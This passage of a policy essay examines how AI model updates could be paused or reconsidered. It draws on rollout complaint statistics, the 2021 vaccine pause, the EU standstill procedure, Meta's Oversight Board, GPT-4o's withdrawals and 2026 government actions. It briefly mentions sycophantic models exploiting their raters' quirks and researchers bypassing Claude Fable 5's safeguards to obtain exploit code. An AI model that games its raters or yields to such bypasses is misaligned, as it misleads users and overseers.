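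A quicker but less strict version of the test did much worse when complaints were misleading and the factor was 1.6. It stopped after 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk. An early alarm is thus a good reason to hold a rollout and test the flagged group directly before concluding that the update harmed it. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low factor and raising it as reports accumulate. They also found that when two groups suffer equally, the test finds the larger one first, as in the chatbot example.

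### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors pause use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six people who had received it had developed clots in the veins of the brain together with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) is the official account. Doctors in Europe had already described similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*).

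The agencies relied on medical judgement, but the complaint score helps explain why six reports could be enough. If harm would make an event 100 times as common, each report adds 4.6 to the score, and two reports close together can pass the threshold of 6.9. In the chatbot example, each complaint adds only 0.7 because people complain about chatbots all the time. A provider should therefore count serious and unusual complaints, such as a complaint that a model encouraged self-harm, separately from the rest.

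The pause lasted ten days and produced new information. By 21 April reviewers had confirmed 15 cases among nearly 8 million doses. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, and three of the 15 patients had died. The agencies warned doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common drug for clots. On 23 April the committee that advises on vaccines voted 10 to 4 to resume use for all adults. The vaccine now carried a warning, but the four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

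The committee had weighed the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing. Resuming use of the vaccine for six months would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 and cause about 26 cases of clotting. The benefits and harms were much closer for women aged 18 to 49. For every million doses they received, the vaccine would prevent six deaths and 56 admissions to intensive care, and cause seven cases of clotting. An update that helps users overall can likewise put most of the risk on one group.

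Researchers disagree about how much harm the pause did. Kohler (2022) gives the highest estimate in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford honours thesis. He modelled how vaccination would have continued without the pause and concluded that by mid-June there were 11 million fewer vaccinated Americans than there would have been without it, which could have led to as many as 500 additional deaths.

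Surveys, however, suggest that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause did not increase hesitancy. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, found that hesitancy among unvaccinated people rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no evidence that the pause affected people's intentions, and suggested that vaccination slowed because most people who were keen to be vaccinated had already had their dose.

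Kohler's figure depends on a guess about how many more people would have come forward just as willing people were running out, so it is probably too high. The surveys measured intentions, not vaccinations, and cannot rule out a smaller loss. They also show that the effect varied. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling before the pause and rose during it. Willingness to take the paused vaccine fell from 49% to 19%.

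The pauses most clearly hurt people with no good alternative. Local health programmes had been using the single-dose vaccine for homeless and housebound people, who are hard to reach twice. *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a PLOS Blogs review of 12 studies, reports that South Africa also paused the vaccine for two weeks and had no other to offer as a large wave of infections began. The review found little sign that the pauses slowed vaccination in Europe and the United States, where people could get other vaccines. This is reassuring for pausing chatbot updates, since a provider can usually keep the old version running. The main exception is an update that fixes something dangerous.

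### False alarms and campaigns

The limit on false alarms accounts only for random variation in complaints. Complaints also rise when a newspaper criticises the company, and some people dislike any change at first. The provider can allow for this by comparing complaints from users of the new version with those from users of the old one. If both groups were the same small size, the larger group in the chatbot example would wait about 3.4 days for a pause instead of 1.5. If the provider used the remaining 99% of users for comparison, the wait would again be about 1.5 days.

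Comparing complaints about the old and new versions works best if people don't know which version they have. The provider could announce the update to everyone without telling anyone whether they had received it. Some people with the old version would blame the update for ordinary faults, and the provider could use their complaints to estimate how much of the rise in complaints came from people expecting problems. But a person whose dictation failed would not know why, so this secrecy is suitable only for short stages.

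Random selection also weakens organised campaigns. If 1,000 people agreed to complain, only about ten of them would be in a 1% stage. Ten extra complaints in a day would normally be too few to pause the rollout on behalf of the group of 60,000. For the group of 1,200, they would raise the score to about 6.7, which is almost enough for a pause. The other 990 complaints would come from people who still had the old version, which would alert a reviewer to the campaign.

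A false alarm does little harm if someone resolves it quickly. The provider could hold the rollout at its current size for a day or two while a reviewer looks at the complaints. It could decide separately whether to restore the old version for users who already have the update. A longer pause would require evidence that the reported fault is real.

### Harms that nobody reports

Users don't complain about harm they enjoy, so complaints can't reveal it. A sycophantic model, for example, may please a user while encouraging a bad decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it, so that its answers look better without being better. Complaints might even fall after such an update, and the score would then count that drop as evidence of safety.

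Complaint counts also leave out people who never use the model, like the voice actor whom a chatbot imitates. A provider would need other triggers for these harms. Concerns from expert testers could pause a stage, as they might have done with GPT-4o, and so could reports from relatives or doctors who see the effects on a user. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that people come to regret, but the results might arrive months after the rollout had finished.

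### Released weights

A provider can pause a rollout only while it controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, people who have downloaded them can keep running them. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point after the GPT-4o reversal, which would have been impossible with an openly released model.

The developer could still run its stages on a hosted version first and publish the weights only after the last stage had finished without a pause. If a fault appeared later, the developer could offer a corrected version but could not make anyone switch. This also benefits users who prefer an older model, because they can keep a copy they already have without needing the power to delay an update.

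## Mandatory reconsideration, and what stays in force meanwhile

Once an objection has delayed an update, the provider has to reconsider the update. This duty achieves little if the provider can satisfy it with an empty answer. People also need a working model in the meantime, so the rules have to specify which version they get.

### Five choices

In the invented health classifier example, a pharmacist objected that the classifier blocked questions nurses routinely ask about medication doses. Suppose a reviewer has found her objection significant and the old classifier is still running. Whoever writes the rules for the next step has five choices, and each includes an option that places almost no burden on the provider.

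| Choice | Option that is easy on the provider | Option that is harder to evade |
|---|---|---|
| Who reconsiders | The team that built the classifier | People outside that team who can see its data and change the release |
| What they examine | Whether the classifier is better on average | The blocked questions, and whether a narrower filter would solve the problem |
| What reasons they publish | A statement that the company considered all feedback | An answer to each distinct objection, with test results and the alternatives they rejected |
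| How long they have | No deadline | 30 days |
| What happens at expiry | The update takes effect | The update lapses unless the provider has published its answer |

The team that built the classifier knows it best and could fix it fastest, but it would have to admit its own mistake, as Anthropic eventually did over Claude Code. A separate panel inside the company has less reason to defend the classifier, although its members still work for the company whose release they are delaying. The board of directors can overrule everyone, but directors are badly placed to study blocked questions about insulin, and their time is better spent on cases where the panel and the release team disagree. An outside body is the most independent but knows the least, so it needs a right to see the provider's records.

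Reconsideration should cover something the first review missed. The provider would not have proposed the classifier without knowing that it did well on average, so the panel should run the pharmacist's questions through both versions. It should then test the simplest change that would satisfy her, such as an exemption for hospital accounts. The panel's published answer could leave out the phrasings that fool the classifier, as long as the outside reviewer saw the full version.

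### What happens when the time runs out

The default at expiry largely determines which side has more bargaining power. Suppose the new classifier would save the provider $10,000 a day, and an exemption for hospitals would cost $200,000 to build.

If the update takes effect automatically after 30 days, the delay costs the provider $300,000. On the first day, the provider would save $100,000 by building the exemption if the pharmacist withdrew her objection in return. After ten days, the remaining delay costs $200,000, the same as the exemption, and from then on the provider does better by waiting. The pharmacist's leverage therefore shrinks every day, however good her evidence is.

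If the update instead lapsed after 30 days and the provider could not propose it again for a year, the provider would stand to lose $3.65 million, about twelve times as much. The power to delay would then be close to a veto. The provider would build the exemption even if the pharmacist were wrong, and might agree to demands unrelated to nurses.

Under a better default, the update lapses only if the provider fails to publish an adequate answer in time. The provider can then keep the update by preparing that answer, which for one classifier might take a few people a week or two. The pharmacist gets a hearing but can't use the threat of a lapse to force concessions from the company.

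The reviewer who judges the answer also needs a deadline. If the reviewer misses it, the update should go ahead. Otherwise, anyone who could delay the reviewer could block the update. Each side would then bear the consequences of its own delay. The default must also take effect automatically, or the provider could keep postponing the update instead of withdrawing it, as the US Department of Energy did with one of its rules.

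### The EU's standstill for national rules

The European Union uses a procedure of this kind, although it binds governments, not companies. A member state that wants a new technical rule, such as a product labelling requirement or a rule for online services, must first send the draft to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The aim is to catch national rules that would obstruct trade between member states.

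The state then has to wait through an initial standstill of three months, which starts on the day the Commission has all the relevant information, according to *EU directive 2015/1535*, a guide from the Irish standards body NSAI. During that time the Commission and the other member states can send comments or issue a "detailed opinion", which objects that the draft may create obstacles to free movement within the EU. The periods below come from the NSAI guide and the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief*.

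| Response to the draft | How long the state must wait | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | Nothing more |
| Comments | 3 months | Take them into account as far as possible; a reply is voluntary |
| Detailed opinion on a rule for products | 6 months | Explain what it intends to do about the opinion |
| Detailed opinion on a rule for online services | 4 months | Explain what it intends to do about the opinion |
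| The Commission blocks the draft because EU legislation on the subject is planned or under way | 12 to 18 months | Wait |

The opening passages of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) say the waiting period should be long enough for a joint examination of proposed amendments, or for the Commission to prepare a law for the whole EU. The state must take account of these proposals when it writes the final text.

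When the standstill ends, the state decides whether to adopt the rule, and it can do so despite a detailed opinion. The Commission may then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice, so a government that only repeats its original reasons risks having to defend them there.

A state that skips the procedure faces a more immediate penalty, because its rule becomes unenforceable. The Court held in *CIA Security* (1996) that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that the state failed to notify. The case concerned a burglar alarm that competitors said lacked approval under Belgian rules. In *Unilever Italia* (2000), the Court extended the penalty to rules that a state notified but adopted during the standstill. A buyer had refused to pay for olive oil because the labels did not comply with a new Italian law, and the Court held that the Italian judge should disregard that law.

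A model provider could borrow the two grades of objection. Most complaints would count as comments, which the provider must consider but need not answer one by one. A few serious ones would extend the delay once, by a fixed amount, and require a written reply.

The penalty is harder to copy because a judge can ignore a law but can't make a replaced model answer as it used to. The nearest equivalent would be to require providers to restore the old version if they released a material update without notice, which works only if they have kept it. The right to object would also need to go to different people. In the EU procedure, it belongs to the Commission and to governments with legal departments. A small manufacturer who would lose sales can ask its government to act but cannot extend the standstill itself.

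### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-documented private example is the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, announced it in 2018, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. People can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases.

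According to the Oversight Board (2024), its orders to restore or remove a particular post bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but it may reject it.

The Board's recommendations are the closer analogy for model updates, since an update changes how a system treats everyone. They are also the more important power in practice, because the Board can hear so few cases. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The report also gives the status of the Board's recommendations as of 18 August 2025.

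| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done the work, or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined it, at once or after studying feasibility | 46 | 15% |
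| Meta left it out of its answer or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The Oversight Board reports that 74% of its recommendations are implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already does. (The first four rows of its table add up to 77%.) *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, restates this as a claim that Meta "has implemented 75%". Published information confirms full or partial implementation for only 34% of the recommendations. The number of recommendations has grown slightly since, and Meta had answered 326 by the end of 2025, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

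A recommendation doesn't suspend anything while Meta considers it. In January 2025 Meta began replacing its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration. The Board didn't criticise the company for acting "hastily" until April, as CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* recounts. Meta asked for the Board's advice before taking the notes system beyond the United States, and the Board accepted the request in November 2025. A standstill would have prevented Meta from deciding whether the Board's review came before or after a change.

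The reviewer also depends on the company for money. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a decision, but it can decline to commit more. In 2024 it added $30 million to fund the Board through 2027, and in May 2026 the Board announced a further $13 million to last through 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company might stop paying after 2028 and was referring fewer cases. A trust protects a reviewer from punishment for one decision, but not from a sponsor gradually losing interest. A mandatory levy on all large providers would be safer.

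At least one Board member, Nossel, wants similar scrutiny for AI. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel criticises the 80-page document in which Anthropic describes how its model should behave. But no other social media company has joined the Board or built an equivalent, so a voluntary scheme may well attract few AI developers.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

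OpenAI reconsidered an update in 2025 although nothing obliged it to. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Subscribers protested at once, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they preferred its warmer tone. Within about a day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. A few days later it was back in their menus, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

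The second withdrawal came on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first. Subscribers got the promised notice 15 days ahead, but they had gained about six months of access, far longer than the 30-day delays in the examples above.

This time OpenAI also gave reasons in its announcement. It said the complaints had shaped two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had changes to their personality, better help with creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

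The first reason partly answers the objection, because the company had found out what people missed and tried to build it into the replacement. The second is much weaker. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people. The share was also bound to be small, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, while most people use ChatGPT free. It also doesn't measure how much each user depended on the model.

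An outside reviewer could have asked OpenAI to compare the old and new models on the work those subscribers described, and to report how many of them had tried the replacement and gone back. That might not have changed the result, because keeping an old model indefinitely is a heavy demand and six months is a reasonable time to switch. But OpenAI chose the length of the reprieve, the evidence and the final notice, and customers who had complained less loudly might have got none of them.

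### Keeping the old version running

The return of GPT-4o also shows that an update can be delayed for some users without being delayed for everyone. Subscribers who wanted the old model could select it while everyone else used GPT-5. Software developers can do the same with a pinned version. If objectors can keep the old version while the provider reconsiders, the provider loses less from the delay and has less reason to fight the objection. This also keeps both versions available for the testing that reconsideration requires.

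A pinned version has to include more than the model's weights. If the pharmacist's complaint is about a new classifier, keeping the old weights behind it doesn't help her. Providers' current promises do not cover such filters. Facchini proposes that every API response identify the version that produced it, which would let objectors check that they were still getting the version they had asked to keep. Chatbot users would need a similar label and a menu that offers the old version.

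Serving an old version costs money even when few people use it, because the machines must hold the whole model in memory. Suppose a model needs 16 specialised chips that rent for $3 an hour each, so that one copy costs $34,560 for 30 days. For the 2,000 people in the earlier example who rely on a retired model, that is about $17 each. If 600,000 speakers of a small language needed ten copies, the cost would be 58 cents each. Small groups are therefore the most expensive to protect per person. These figures leave out the cost of engineers to maintain two systems and the value of the provider's other uses for scarce chips.

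The provider could reduce the bill by offering slower answers or limiting how much each person can use. Storing a model costs far less than running it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which costs tens of dollars a month. According to Facchini, Anthropic already promises to preserve the weights of its models for as long as the company exists. A successful objection could therefore still bring back a retired model, although preserving the weights doesn't help someone whose software has already stopped working.

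Pinning protects only people who choose the model. Suppose an investment fund switched from DeepSeek-V3.1 to its successor, whose funding decisions favoured elite universities much more strongly in Facchini's audit. A founder from an ordinary university could not ask the fund to judge her pitch with the old version, and would probably not know that it had changed models. An interim measure for people like her has to bind the business that uses the model. The fund could keep the old version for all its decisions until the objection was settled, or have a person review each rejection. The provider could rarely arrange this alone, because it often can't tell what its customers use the model for.

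Pinning also fails when the old version is the dangerous one. Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 to block a known way around the model's safeguards. The classifier also blocked some harmless requests from programmers, who would have had a fair objection to it. But a pinned version without the classifier would have left the safeguards open to bypass by anyone who could use that version, including people who had objected so that they could bypass them.

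The EU directive exempts urgent measures to protect public health or safety from the standstill. An AI scheme could similarly let an urgent safety fix take effect at once, and the provider would reconsider it afterwards. To stop providers from calling every update urgent, the fix could expire after 30 days unless the provider published its reasons and the outside reviewer accepted that the danger was real. In the meantime the provider could offer the older behaviour to a small number of programmers whose identity and work it had checked.

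### Restating the decision

A developer could comply with all of this by waiting out the delay, publishing its original reasons at greater length and releasing the update unchanged. A suspensive power permits this, but the power would be pointless if developers did so nearly every time, whatever the evidence.

Meta has sometimes decided for itself that it has complied with the Board's recommendations. For example, it replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, with the Meta Content Library, a change similar to retiring a model that people rely on. The Board recommended that the new tool do at least as much as the old one. It would consider this done when a survey showed that at least 75% of a representative sample of users could reasonably continue their research. In the second half of 2025, Meta closed the recommendation as complete, though only partly implemented.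 It cited its improvements to the tool and its continuing contact with users, but reported no survey result.

The Board had also asked Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to the new tool within three weeks of their applying. As proof, it wanted a list of those users and how long each had waited. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, though it could have reported the waiting times without names. It marked this recommendation complete as well.

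Reconsideration went better in two other cases, where Meta changed its original position although it could have repeated it. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. The Board argued in 2024 that it often carries no praise, and Meta adopted most of the proposed changes. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. During the 2022 protests in Iran, the Board persuaded Meta to allow a slogan against the country's supreme leader that the company had treated as a threat.

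These successes are the best available evidence that public reasons and an outside reviewer make it harder for a company to leave its rules unchanged, but they don't prove it. Meta might have relaxed some of the rules anyway, and there is no similar company without a board to compare it with. The Board chose the examples and has an interest in looking effective, though it also admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. The rise in posts comes from comparing two periods, and events in the Middle East could explain part of it.

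In the CrowdTangle cases, the Board was right to state in advance what would count as compliance, because anyone can now see that Meta did not meet the test. But Meta suffered no consequence for closing the file. This suggests that in an AI scheme the reviewer should decide whether the provider's answer is adequate, and that an inadequate answer should extend the delay.

The extension needs a limit, or a hostile reviewer could block an update permanently by rejecting every answer. One further 30-day period would be enough to make an empty reply expensive. In the classifier example, it would cost the provider another $300,000, more than the exemption for hospitals would cost. After that, the provider could go ahead with the update, with the pharmacist's objection, its own answer and the reviewer's verdict published together.

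## Delays imposed by public authorities

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, governments can stop a release outright. The US government did so in June 2026, and all users of Anthropic's newest model lost access to it for 19 days. Two years earlier, Meta had planned to train its AI on Europeans' posts, but it postponed the training by 11 months after a privacy group complained and the Irish regulator asked it to wait.

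The American authority imposed its delay on its own judgment, on security grounds, while the European authority acted after people spoke up for those affected. Only the European case resembles a suspensive power for users, and neither case involved an ordinary chatbot update.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to produce two things.

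The first was a classified set of tests of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

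The order's 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", though summaries often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives had argued that a review that long would slow releases.

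On paper, the government gets only notice and a chance to comment, the two weakest powers on the scale that runs up to a veto. It has no power to delay a release, so a developer could hear its objections on the last day and release the model anyway. The order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The order creates no right that users or anyone else can enforce against the government, and it does not mention updates to models already in service.

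### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier US use of export controls of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

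Both models had been released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut them off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The directive stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

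Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. But they come from the company's tests of its own product, and because the government's letter lacked details, outsiders have no government case to compare them with.

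The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, with its new safety classifier.

The delay led to a re-examination and a changed product within three weeks. Anthropic lists the government, Amazon and other partners as participants in the review, but no group of users. A programmer who thought the old safeguards were too strict had no way to say so before the stricter ones took effect.

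The directive was badly designed as a suspensive power. It had no end date, so it was unclear what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Yet the company does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute that makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

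### The gated release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. It had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and intended to release the model to everyone on 26 June. At their request, it instead began with "a small group of trusted partners" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and told the government who they were.

OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) noted that OpenAI was nevertheless cooperating while the government worked out how to evaluate new models. The broad release of GPT-5.6 came 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

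OpenAI used the preview to check whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. This made the preview similar to the first stage of a rollout, but with a poor sample. A random 1% of users would include some disabled people and some speakers of small languages, while a list of trusted partners would include them only by accident. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

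OpenAI's announcement describes no fault that officials had found in the model. Nor does it cite any law that obliged the company to wait.

### A framework that nobody may read

Two days after the 1 August deadline, a White House official confirmed that officials had finished the voluntary framework on time but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

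More than 25 organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had by then shown it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this entrenches the biggest laboratories, since everyone else has to prepare for a review without knowing its rules.

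In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after the Fable 5 directive no developer can treat a government request as voluntary. It imagines officials naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other's, but offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president.

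De Mooy is more useful on design. She accepts that review before release is reasonable for models that could help attackers, and asks what a fair version would contain. Her answers include:

- published categories of capability, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether officials will review the model
- a maximum length for the review, after which the developer may release the model by default
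- written reasons for every decision, and an appeal to a different authority
- yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, for how long and with what result.

The second item would turn the review into a true suspensive power. To get more time, officials would have to invoke a specific legal authority and state their grounds. The House of Lords has a similar default.

De Mooy acknowledges that there is a security case for keeping part of the framework secret. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid would also show people how to do it, and a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them. These risks justify hiding the tests, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many days a review may last or where a developer can appeal. By the standard of US export controls, the White House is keeping far more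 secret than it needs to. De Mooy points out that the US has long published the encryption key length that triggers those controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. Six technology companies had signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. A new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials is to consult consumers and public interest groups, among others, and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI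 Responsibility Accord* (2026). The consultation covers federal policy and gives nobody a say over a particular release.

After the elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats won both chambers, Congress may change the rules for official review of AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act bill to expand incident reporting and add audits where AI systems help build new models. A business leaders' group wants the government to have authority to halt models that carry catastrophic risks. Both proposals would strengthen official review without letting users start one.

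### What the EU can require

The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for these models, which sets out how a developer can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused.

A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains how the developer assessed the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim version at once.

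The Code also requires the developer to revise the report if something, such as new tools, further training or a larger computing budget for each answer, materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before the change reaches the market and send the revised report within five business days of completing it.

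This comes closer to a rule for updates than anything in the American order, but it has no standstill period, unlike the EU's procedure for national technical rules. The developer may send the AI Office its report on the day of release and need not wait for a reply. As under California's SB 53, the report concerns large-scale dangers, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material.

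Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can ask for documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

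On paper, the Commission's power to recall a model goes far beyond delay, since a recall need not have an end date. The Commission is not known to have used this power against any model.

Under the EU AI Act, a business that builds its own product on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. The complaint must give reasons and name the provisions concerned. A complaint does not delay an update, and the Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to decide what to do about it. Users of the business's product have no such right against the model's developer, but they can complain to a national authority about breaches of the Act.

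### Meta's AI training on European posts

In May 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It relied on the "legitimate interests" clause of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a company use personal data without consent if its interests outweigh the harm to the people concerned. Users could object by filling in a form.

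The Austrian privacy group noyb thought Meta should have asked for consent. On 6 June it filed complaints with regulators in 11 countries and asked them to use an urgent procedure that lets a regulator impose temporary measures for up to three months. Eight days later Meta announced a pause. It said the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, had asked for one on behalf of its European counterparts.

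No regulator had issued an order. The Irish commission can go to court to compel a company to act, however, and did so that August over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend the practice.

Meta's pause lasted 347 days, until 27 May 2025. During the pause, the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, how the law applied to AI training. The board replied in December 2024 that legitimate interests could be a valid basis if the company passed a three-part test. Meta then revised its plans. According to the commission, it wrote clearer notices, made the objection form easier to use, gave people more time to object, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the models' output.

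In April 2025 Meta began notifying users again and promised to honour every objection, including those from the year before. It started training about six weeks later.

This is the closest case on record to the use of a suspensive power over AI. Affected people had a representative, the company stopped, an outside body settled a disputed question, and the company went ahead with a modified plan. The losing side could not veto that plan. noyb still wanted consent instead of a right to opt out, and threatened to sue. A German consumer association asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused four days before the training began.

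But the match is only partial. The dispute concerned the data used to train a model, and the GDPR gives people rights over their data. A subscriber who lost GPT-4o could not have brought a similar complaint, because no comparable law covers how a chatbot behaves. Each objection in 2025 also protected only the objector's own posts, so no number of objections could have delayed the training for everyone.

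The delay also disadvantaged Europeans. Meta held back its AI assistant in the EU, arguing that it would be second-rate without local data, and did not release even a limited version until March 2025. It is unclear how much of that wait the regulators caused, since Meta released the assistant before it began training on local data. In Britain, which has its own regulator, Meta announced in September 2024 that it would resume its training plans, so the same objections delayed them by about three months there.

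### TikTok Lite

A regulator stopped a new feature of TikTok Lite, its rewards scheme, within days. TikTok released this smaller version of its app in France and Spain in April 2024. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had launched its TikTok Lite rewards scheme without doing this, and was particularly concerned that children might become addicted. On 22 April 2024, it opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the scheme throughout the EU. TikTok voluntarily suspended the scheme two days later.

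On 5 August, 105 days after the case opened, the Commission made TikTok's promises legally binding. TikTok agreed to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal, while the rest of the app remained available.

The Commission opened the proceedings itself, without needing a group of users to complain first. In that respect the case is closer to the Fable 5 suspension than to Meta's. Unlike in the American case, the Commission published its grounds at the start, so TikTok knew what it had to answer and everyone else could judge whether the concern was reasonable. But the suspension became a ban, so the case is a poor example of a power that only delays.

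### Who can start a delay

The four cases differ most in who could set the process going and what they had to show.

| Case | Who acted | Legal basis | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
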